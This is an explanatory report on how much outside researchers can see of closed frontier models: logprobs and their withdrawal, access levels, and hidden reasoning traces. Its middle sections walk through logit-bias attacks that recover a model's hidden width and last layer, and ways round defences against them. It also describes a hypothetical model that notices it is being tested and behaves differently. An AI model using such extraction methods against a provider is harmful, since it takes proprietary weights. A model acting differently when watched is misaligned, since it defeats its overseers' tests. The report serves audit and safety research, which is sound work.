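# External researcher access to the internals of closed frontier models

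## What a closed model keeps from outsiders

A closed model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's chat window or API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and get answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The leading models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are closed.

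Most customers only need to send a model text and get text back, but people who want to check a model often need more access. They may want to know whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary questions don't reveal, whether a safeguard withstands attempts to get around it, or whether the developer's account of its own tests is accurate. Companies increasingly cite outside tests when arguing that a model is safe to release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The testers usually see far less of the model than the company's own staff do.

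### One sentence on its way through a model

Suppose a customer sends a language model the words "She poured the tea into the". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Little about this step is secret, and customers even pay by the token. OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026) lists a standard rate for GPT-6 Sol of $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received.

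The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists and mixes information from earlier words into later ones. The numbers at an intermediate layer are the model's activations. Halfway through, the list for the final "the" might already encode that the missing word names an object that holds liquid. The developer can record all of these numbers, but an ordinary API customer sees none of them.

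At the end the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide by the sum of all the results. With a toy vocabulary of four words and made-up logits, the numbers come out like this:

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 66% | −0.42 |
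| mug | 4 | 24% | −1.42 |
| pot | 3 | 9% | −2.42 |
| sink | 1 | 1% | −4.42 |

The last column holds the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. Logprobs preserve the differences between logits (cup and mug differ by exactly 1 in both columns) and lose only a constant shared by every token, so anyone who can read the logprobs has most of what the final layer produced. The developer has the whole table, for tens of thousands of tokens or more. In the past, developers have let customers see some logprobs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without them on 3 September 2026, and did not mention them when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

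Finally, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Two common settings affect the draw. Temperature divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cup" from 66% to 87%. The top_p setting keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as are needed to reach a given total probability, so a value of 0.8 leaves only "cup" and "mug". GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values for either setting. Its customers get the word "cup", drawn at settings that OpenAI chose, and cannot tell from one answer whether "mug" was almost as likely or had no chance of being drawn.

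A reasoning model repeats this loop many times before it answers, and the text it produces along the way is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The developer can store the full trace and decides whether outsiders get all of it, a summary or nothing.

Customers also do not interact with the model alone. Developers add classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks the model's longer autonomous work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. A customer whose request is refused may be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from one of these other systems.

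### What the developer can do with the internals

The weights, unlike the activations, are the same for every input, so anyone who has them can run the model on any sentence and recompute everything described above. That is why companies guard the weights more closely than anything else about a model.

A gradient lists, for each weight, how much a chosen score would change if that weight were nudged slightly. If the right word in the tea example was "mug", the model's error is 1.42, the logprob of "mug" with its sign reversed, and the gradient shows which way to move each weight to reduce that error. Training consists of a vast number of these small moves, and the rule that defines the error is called the loss function. Researchers can also compute gradients for the input, which show which words of a prompt to change to push the model towards an answer it should refuse. This finds weak spots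 much faster than guessing.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that seems to stand for one concept. A researcher might find a pattern that is strong whenever a text concerns hot drinks and weak elsewhere. The label "hot drinks" is the researcher's interpretation, and the pattern may respond to something else, such as cosy domestic scenes. One check is steering, in which the researcher artificially strengthens the pattern while the model runs on "He sat down and ordered a" and sees whether "coffee" becomes more likely. If it does, the pattern has some causal effect on the output. Finding the pattern requires read access to the activations, and steering requires write access.

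Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights. A shop might fine-tune a model on a few hundred of its own replies to customers so that the model's answers match its tone. A safety researcher might fine-tune it on answers to dangerous questions to see whether an ability hidden by earlier training comes back. Developers sometimes offer fine-tuning through an API, where the customer uploads the examples and the developer trains the model on its own servers without releasing the weights.

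The developer also keeps several versions of a model that it does not release. Checkpoints are copies saved at different points in training. The base model is the version produced by pre-training on a large amount of text, before the developer trains it to act as an assistant. A helpful-only model follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones, so if it fails at a dangerous task, the cause is more likely to be a lack of ability than a refusal.

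### Black, grey, white and outside the box

Security testers have long classified their work by how much of a system they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies their terms to AI to argue that audits based only on queries fall short. The terms are useful whether or not one accepts that argument.

With black-box access, outsiders design inputs, send them to the model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited inside information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives outsiders the full system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. "De facto white-box" access falls just short of this, because outsiders can indirectly run any computation they want on the model but cannot copy the weights. Researchers have proposed several forms of structured access, which lets outsiders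 work on parts of a model through a controlled interface while the weights stay in place.

Casper and colleagues list what each kind of access permits. Black-box access is enough for running test sets, writing attacks by hand and some automated attacks. Attacks guided by token probabilities need at least grey-box access to those probabilities. Fine-tuning, gradient-based attacks and the study of internal mechanisms all require de facto white-box access. Full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the model. By this list, a researcher loses very little when the weights stay with the developer, provided that the interface is good enough, but an interface that permits arbitrary computation is hard to build and to secure.

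Outside-the-box access covers information that nobody can get from the model itself, such as its training data, methods, source code, deployment plans and internal test results. It is independent of the other three kinds of access, since a person can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on, and an auditor can read internal documents without ever querying the model. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, companies were publicly known to have given outside auditors black-box access and limited documents such as model cards, the short summaries that developers publish with a model.

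### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Two years later Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, published a more detailed scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities. It describes access along three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have. The information covers training data, the configuration in which the company will deploy the model, internal test results, and safeguards. The scheme uses these dimensions to define three access levels, each of which includes the one below it.

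| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; classifiers on or off | Broad topics in and out of the training data; standing instructions to the model; safeguards and their performance; bare assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; logprobs; classifier responses | Also tool and sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
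| AL3 | Also all activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; the classifiers themselves | Also a breakdown of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; classifier thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result or where technical protections make white-box work safe. It also matches the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. This matching is the paper's own interpretation, and it acknowledges that the code leaves room for others.

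AL1 is labelled "black-box", but it gives evaluators far more access than paying customers get. Customers cannot query a model before release, switch off its classifiers or ask for the helpful-only version. Evaluators do not always get full AL1 access. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the table. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, and that the evidence for its value came from open ones. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies at that time.

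Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from "grey-box" access, while Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on custom data. Charnock and colleagues also include some activations in their general description of grey-box access, but their AL2 list omits activations, which appear only at AL3. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have had nothing more than logprobs, or may have been able to fine-tune the model, so it is safer to ask what the access included.

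More access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. Logprobs, for instance, let an evaluator reach a statistically firm result from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is still very hard to find by querying, even for someone who has the full training data and the developer's specification of the model.

### Who is asking

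Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, treat every access decision as three choices: which part of the model to open, what may be done with it (sample, inspect, fine-tune, modify), and which group gets permission. They criticize most research for looking at access for the general public and neglecting other groups. For closed models, access varies most among those other groups.

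Academics mostly have the same access as any other customer. They pay for the API and get what it returns, and the terms can change. OpenAI pointed the model name chat-latest to a new version on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, so an experiment that used that name in early October would run on a different model if repeated in December. Some companies have set up programmes for outside researchers, such as OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, which Casper and colleagues describe as support for the company's own evaluations.

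Independent evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, get access by agreement with the developer, often before a model's release. OpenAI has given METR access to reasoning traces and an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is a limited form of outside-the-box information, since METR did not receive the results themselves.

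A contracted auditor checks a developer against a standard or a set of claims, under an engagement letter and usually a non-disclosure agreement. Contracted auditors in other industries use temporary accounts and supervised document rooms, which Charnock and colleagues take as a model for AI. The contract makes it easier for a company to show sensitive material but harder for the public to learn what the auditor saw. The distinction between auditors and independent evaluators is less clear in practice, because evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access also sign its terms.

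Government institutes have had some of the deepest access on record. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safeguard classifiers, along with classifier scores and details of how the safeguards work and their known vulnerabilities. This helped the institutes look for ways around the safeguards. The access covered the defences around the models, and Charnock and colleagues do not count it as white-box access to the models themselves.

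Companies also vet some customers. Since August 2026, approved security teams have been able to apply to OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for tasks such as penetration testing. Approval gives them a more specialised model to query, but their access is still black-box.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its activations and gradients, but the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In late November, four months was still the latest overall estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, up from around three months in October 2025. The lag is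 longer in some fields that matter for safety. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on hacking skills as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other estimates are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model first reached 93 days earlier. He adds that companies may have reached such scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap between open models and developers' in-house models is larger than any of these estimates. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it also warns that faulty hosting of open models may have inflated the gap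 measured on private tests.

Open models trail closed ones by only three or four months, and for many purposes an open model will do. A researcher who wants to know whether a method for finding features works at all can test it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, if she has the hardware to run it. The files of its predecessor, Kimi K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving that model lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, describes Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most who hold it. It also counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so these releases give researchers white-box access but little outside-the-box access.

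Researchers cannot settle a question about a particular closed model by studying an open one. For example, a clean result on Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a hidden trigger, or whether its low rate of deception in tests would hold outside them, because a different company trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on different data with different methods. Closed models are also at the frontier, so a new dangerous ability is likely to appear in them first, some months before anyone can download a model that has it.

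## Next-token probabilities and their withdrawal from commercial APIs

For some years, several commercial APIs returned log probabilities with the text, usually for the token the model produced and a few of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI and Google have since stopped doing this for their newest models, and Anthropic appears never to have done it.

### What researchers do with logprobs

Logprobs let a tester measure directly how likely a model is to give a particular answer. Suppose a model should always answer "no" to some question but answers "yes" with a probability of 0.01. A tester without logprobs has to ask repeatedly and count the "yes" answers. After *n* calls, the standard error of her estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Reducing it to 10% of the true value, or 0.001, takes 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 calls. If the API returns the logprob of "yes", she needs only one call. For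 an answer with a probability of 0.0001, the same relative precision takes about a million calls without logprobs, and such rare answers matter when millions of people use a model.

A logprob covers only one token. A tester can add up the logprobs of all the tokens in a longer answer, but the sum gives the log probability of that exact wording, and a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

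Logprobs also make tests of ability less noisy by removing the randomness of sampling answers. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70% on each of 100 multiple-choice questions, a score based on one sampled answer per question varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, enough to hide a small difference between two models. Averaging the probabilities of the right options instead gives about 70% every time. The choice of questions still adds uncertainty.

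A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Businesses have also used logprobs to gauge a model's confidence. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer whose software answered questions from documents said they had used logprobs to judge how far to trust each answer, but had to stop when they moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini.

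The obvious substitute for logprobs is to ask the model how confident it is. Researchers used to advise against this because models overstated their confidence and favoured round numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that this advice is out of date. Hsiao compared models' grades of summaries with those of human experts. On the more subjective questions, scores built from logprobs held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and had it argue both sides first. On a separate test of factual accuracy, these additions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from about 9% to under 4%. For grading, the loss of logprobs may matter little. But stated confidence is itself text the model generates, and a developer could train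 a model to sound less sure without changing how it chooses its answers.

Other uses of logprobs have no such substitute. Surprisal, which is the logprob with its sign reversed, measures how unexpected a word is. In the tea example it is 0.42 for "cup" and 4.42 for "sink". Psycholinguists compare it with the time readers spend on each word. Researchers looking for memorised training data give a model a passage and add up the surprisal. If the total is very low for a page of a novel and much higher for a close paraphrase, the novel was probably in the training data, though stock phrases can also produce low totals.

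Both of these uses need logprobs for text that the researcher supplies. OpenAI's API once returned them to customers who combined the `echo` and `logprobs` settings. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI removed this combination in 2023. Researchers therefore lost this access well before the current round of withdrawals.

### Catching a silent change

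Regulators who assess a model and scientists who publish results on it rely on the company continuing to serve the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses logprobs to check this. The researchers send the single letter "x" ten times, each time asking for one token in reply and recording the logprobs of the most likely tokens. They average the results for each token and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. Then they shuffle the two sets of replies together many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. Comparing one reply from each date would not be enough, because logprobs fluctuate. GPT-4.1, for example, returned slightly different numbers for the same request throughout two weeks in August 2025.

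The method was tested on 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, some altered by as little as one step of fine-tuning. The table compares it with two methods that use only text. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected |
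|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 | 1 in 16 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies | 67.0% | $146 | 1 in 2 |

A few hundred dollars a year is not much for someone monitoring a single model, and the algebra questions come close to logprobs on average accuracy. Logprobs matter more for detecting small changes or monitoring many models at once. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights.

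Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks. Their method cannot distinguish between new weights, a new hidden instruction and a different chip as the cause. It works only on APIs that return logprobs, so nobody can use it on GPT-6 Astra.

### Why logits reveal the last layer

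Logprobs also carry information about the model's weights. By the last step of the computation, the model has reduced the whole text to one list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, often a few thousand. To get a logit for every token, the model multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row per token:

logits = *W* × *h*

*W* is part of the weights, so only *h* changes from prompt to prompt. The table shows a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two.

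| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *h* = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, *h* = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, *h* = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| mug | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| pot | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| sink | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| lap | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The five logits depend on only two numbers that vary between prompts, so every column of logits is a weighted sum of the two columns of *W*. Once an outsider has two outputs that are not multiples of each other, every later output is a weighted sum of those two. Here, the third output is twice the first minus the second in every row.

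An outsider can find the width without seeing *W* or *h*. She collects outputs until she can build any new one from those she already has, and the number she needed is the width. The outputs from many prompts form a table *Q* = *W* × *H*, where *H* has only as many rows as the width, so the rank of *Q* (the number of columns needed to build all the others) cannot exceed the width. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, she would collect slightly more than 4,096 outputs. Because computers round their numbers, in practice she looks for a sharp drop in how much each new output adds.

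She can also work out the third output from the first two and only two of its values. If it gives 3 for "cup" and −1 for "mug", she can solve 2*a* + *b* = 3 and *a* + 3*b* = −1 to get *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, then fill in "pot", "sink" and "lap".

The method also works on the logprobs that commercial APIs return. For each prompt, these differ from the logits by a constant, which a researcher can remove by subtracting the logprob for "cup" from the others. The remaining four numbers are (−1, 1, −1, 0) for the first prompt, (2, 3, −3, 5) for the second and (−4, −1, 1, −5) for the third, so the third set is again twice the first minus the second.

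She can recover *W* only up to a transformation that a matching change in *h* would cancel out. For example, doubling every number in *W* and halving every *h* leaves the outputs the same, and many other paired changes do too.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, too few to reveal the pattern directly. But customers could also use logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use it to block or favour certain words. An attacker could add a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was most likely without the bias. Subtracting the bias and comparing each of the four with that token gave four true logit differences per call.

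Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used this method to find the widths of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
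| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the whole last layer only from ada and babbage, and withheld the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs for under $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They reasoned that faulty outputs could only push this number up and that developers usually choose powers of two, so they guessed a true width of 4,096. That guess is less certain than the Carlini figures because OpenAI did not confirm it and did not always choose powers of two (babbage-002's width is 1,536).

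Carlini and colleagues considered the leak a security flaw, although they saw no immediate practical harm in it and no obvious way to extend it past the last layer, whereas Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to keep it because outsiders could use it for audits. The set of outputs a model can produce works like a signature. In tests on Pythia-70m, a small open model with published checkpoints, an output matched the checkpoint that produced it but no neighbouring one. An auditor could use the signature to catch a company reselling someone else's open model under its own name. If the logits changed while the signature stayed the same, the auditor could infer that the provider had altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

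OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The team listed possible defences, including removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. Refusing those requests makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it, because an attacker can gradually raise a token's bias until that token becomes the most likely, then calculate its logit from the bias needed. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on that added cost. They estimated that mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,000 without logprobs and about $500 with them. Removing logit bias would have stopped the known attacks even if logprobs had stayed.

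### What a top-K limit protects

An API with a top-K limit returns logprobs for only the K most likely tokens. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that how much this limit hides about a single prediction depends on whether the API returns probabilities or raw logits.

In the tea example with K = 2, a customer sees 66% for "cup" and 24% for "mug", and knows that the other words share the remaining 10%, but not how they divide it. If the API returned the raw logits 5 and 4 instead, she would know only that the two hidden logits are no higher than 4, so the hidden words could have anything from 0% to 35% between them. In a real model, with more than 100,000 hidden tokens, the difference in uncertainty is much larger. For a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with K = 20, an average of 91%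 of the probability was uncertain with raw logits and only 18% with normalised logprobs. The commercial APIs that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned normalised logprobs.

Researchers often need the probabilities that the API hides. A harmful answer with a probability of 0.01 may well rank below fifth place, in which case a top-5 limit gives only an upper bound on its probability, and the researcher still has to make the 9,900 calls to estimate it.

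Nie and colleagues then tested whether the limit protects a model's abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on school maths problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and tried to pass the gain on to a copy of the original model, a technique known as distillation. Training on top-K logprobs for maths prompts recovered 12% of the gain, and training on complete logits recovered 56%. Training on 2,000 written answers, which any paying customer can collect, recovered 96%. On a coding task the limit gave no protection, since top-K logprobs recovered 46% of the gain and complete logits 44%.

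These experiments used tiny models, and the copy had the same architecture as the original, which makes copying easier than it would be for a rival company. The methods may rank differently at larger scale. Still, hiding logprobs does little to stop someone who has text the model generated.

### What providers return now

As of 21 October 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructed developers to remove the logprob settings from any request unless its reasoning effort was "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so customers can get logprobs from them by switching off reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, so if the GPT-6 rule carries over to them, they do not return logprobs at any setting.

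Logprob access is less predictable with the GPT-5 models. Hsiao reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five alternatives per token, down from 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and only in some configurations. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got logprobs from both models with reasoning off. Their requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error, though one developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reported that the logprobs came back empty when he made the models reply in a fixed format, which a researcher would use to sort answers into categories.

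Google temporarily moved in the opposite direction. Customers had long asked for logprobs, and some who tried them hit a daily cap after three calls, as one complained in *Get logprobs at output token level*. In July 2025 Google launched the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and Dong (2025) promised developers in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box".

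Hsiao dates Google's withdrawal of logprobs to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text but to 3.0 Pro in the appendix. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had been getting logprobs from preview versions of both models until their requests began to fail one day, so Google most likely switched them off after the previews launched. By August 2026, logprobs were gone from the whole Gemini 3 family. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked for a clear answer in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply on Google's forum was that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was working as intended.

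The table gives the latest position for each provider, with the date of the evidence.

| Provider | Models | Logprobs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Apparently none | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Top 5, only with reasoning off | Hsiao, September 2026, and forum tests |
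| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Top 20 | Hsiao, September 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3 family | None | Reply to J_Kvt, August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top 20, though one user reported a cut-off for 2.5 models | Hsiao, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | All Claude models | None, now or earlier | Hsiao, September 2026 |
| xAI | All models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many APIs | Between 5 and 20 | Chauvin and colleagues, December 2025 |
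| Various hosts | Open models such as DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral | Depends on the host | Chauvin and colleagues, December 2025 |

The xAI entry is a year old and may be out of date. The host's policy matters less for open models, since anyone with enough hardware can run them and read every logit.

### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI and Google have stated their rules without explaining them. A request that breaks OpenAI's rule returns the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and the company's guide gives no reason. J_Kvt asked Google whether its change was a bug or a strategic decision and was told that it was intended, but not why. Outsiders therefore have to judge the likely explanations by how well they fit the timing and pattern of the changes.

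The risk of last-layer theft does not explain the withdrawal well. The 2024 attacks needed logit bias, which the companies could have removed while keeping logprobs. More than a year after those attacks, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with 20 logprobs per token and Google launched its logprob feature. OpenAI's rule is also a poor defence against these attacks. GPT-6 Sol presumably uses the same last layer whether or not it reasons first, so an attacker could study it with reasoning off.

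Distillation is a more serious worry for companies, and logprobs do help somewhat in copying a model. But written answers helped far more in Nie and colleagues' maths experiment, and companies still sell those. A developer worried about distillation would gain more by hiding the reasoning trace, as OpenAI does, than by withholding logprobs.

The reasoning explanation fits OpenAI's record best. Users on its forum trace the absence of logprobs to o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the rule for GPT-6 also removes the temperature and top_p settings when reasoning is on. Logprobs are less informative in that mode because a reasoning model usually settles on its answer in the trace, so by the time it writes the answer, the chosen word has a probability close to 100%. If a model reaches "yes" in 1% of its traces, the logprob from one call will show near-certainty for whichever answer that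 trace reached, and the tester again needs thousands of calls to find the 1%. Losing logprobs on a reasoning model therefore matters less to the tester than the figure of 9,900 calls suggests, but it still removes the cheap check for silent changes. Reasoning models can return logprobs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

The companies may also want to protect the reasoning trace itself. Researchers have reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities. The trace, like a prompt, is text that precedes the answer, so the same method might recover some of it. Neither company gives this reason in the guides and replies quoted here, but it would explain why OpenAI allows logprobs only when there is no trace to hide.

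## Hidden and summarized reasoning

Reasoning traces could help researchers because they can contain a plan to cheat, a guess that the model is being tested, or the right answer to a question the model then gets wrong. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each restricted how much of this text ordinary customers can read, and OpenAI may also be withholding logprobs to protect it.

### What a customer may receive

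The raw trace is the exact text the model wrote before answering. A summary is a shorter version of the raw trace written by another model. An encrypted trace is the raw trace in scrambled form, which the customer stores and sends back but cannot read. The customer may also get no trace, either because the company returns only the answer or because the model answered without writing one.

Encrypted traces exist because a model often needs its earlier reasoning again. Suppose a travel company's software asks a model to plan a trip, and the model stops halfway to request train times. The software looks them up and sends them in a new request. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again why it needed the train times. The model's provider can therefore give the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the train times.

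| What the customer gets | What she can read | What she can study |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Everything the model wrote | The model's written reasoning |
| Summary | Another model's shorter account | The model and the summarizer together |
| Encrypted trace | Nothing | At most, whether sending it back changes the next answer |
| No trace | Nothing | The answer alone |

For research, a summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the raw trace. Suppose a researcher asks a model to tidy a company's files, including a document labelled "passwords". In its raw trace the model writes, "This company has one employee and an obvious password file. It's probably a test, so I'll leave the file alone." The summary she receives reads, "Sorted the folders by date and left the password file unopened." The summary is accurate, but it omits the model's suspicion that it was being tested. She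 needs to know this because the model might have opened the file if it had thought the company was real.

Now suppose she runs the task a thousand times and counts the summaries that mention a test. If the summarizer never invents such a remark, her count depends on two rates:

share of summaries that mention a test = share of raw traces that mention one × share of those mentions that the summarizer keeps

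Suppose 30% of model A's reasoning traces mention a test, and its summarizer keeps one mention in ten. A researcher who sees only the summaries would find mentions in 3% of them. If 6% of model B's traces mention a test and its summarizer keeps half of the mentions, she would also find 3%. She would report that the two models mention tests equally often, although A does so five times as often. Her count would also change if the company replaced the summarizer but not the model. To correct for this, she would need raw traces paired with their summaries, which only the company has.

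### How the companies came to hide traces

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) printed raw reasoning traces for a few sample problems and announced that users would see only a summary written by a model. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies, and it did not want users to see a trace without that training. The company admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

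Google moved later and met more resistance. At its I/O conference in May 2025, it replaced raw traces with summaries in AI Studio, the website where developers try out its models. It also added summaries to the API, which had returned no reasoning since Google removed the raw traces. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, one developer wrote that he and others had boasted of Google as the only company willing to show raw reasoning, and that the traces had helped them find where the model went wrong. He said users had already found a workaround, but he would not post it in case Google closed it.

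Google's staff conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging and for checking Gemini's assumptions. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind whom VentureBeat identified in its account, gave the fullest defence. He wrote that very few users of the Gemini app read the raw thoughts, and that the model still reasoned in full behind the summary. He pointed developers who needed continuity between requests to Google's new encrypted traces, called thought signatures. He also accepted that developers had good uses for raw thoughts, and expected that access to them could become a critical requirement as models did more of their work while reasoning. He did not mention safety or copying by rivals.

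*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the time of o1's launch, reports that Anthropic had already been having its models write short passages of reasoning hidden from users for some months. In February 2025 Anthropic showed users the full reasoning trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May.

These choices do not bind developers of open-weight models. Anyone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines can read every token it generates.

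### What a rival could do with traces

Raw traces would be especially useful to rivals who want to copy a model by distillation. Suppose the answer to a hard geometry problem is "12". A rival who trains only on the answer gives her model one or two tokens to learn from, and they don't show the method. A 3,000-token trace would include the choice of method, a wrong turn and the check that caught it, and her model would learn to predict each step.

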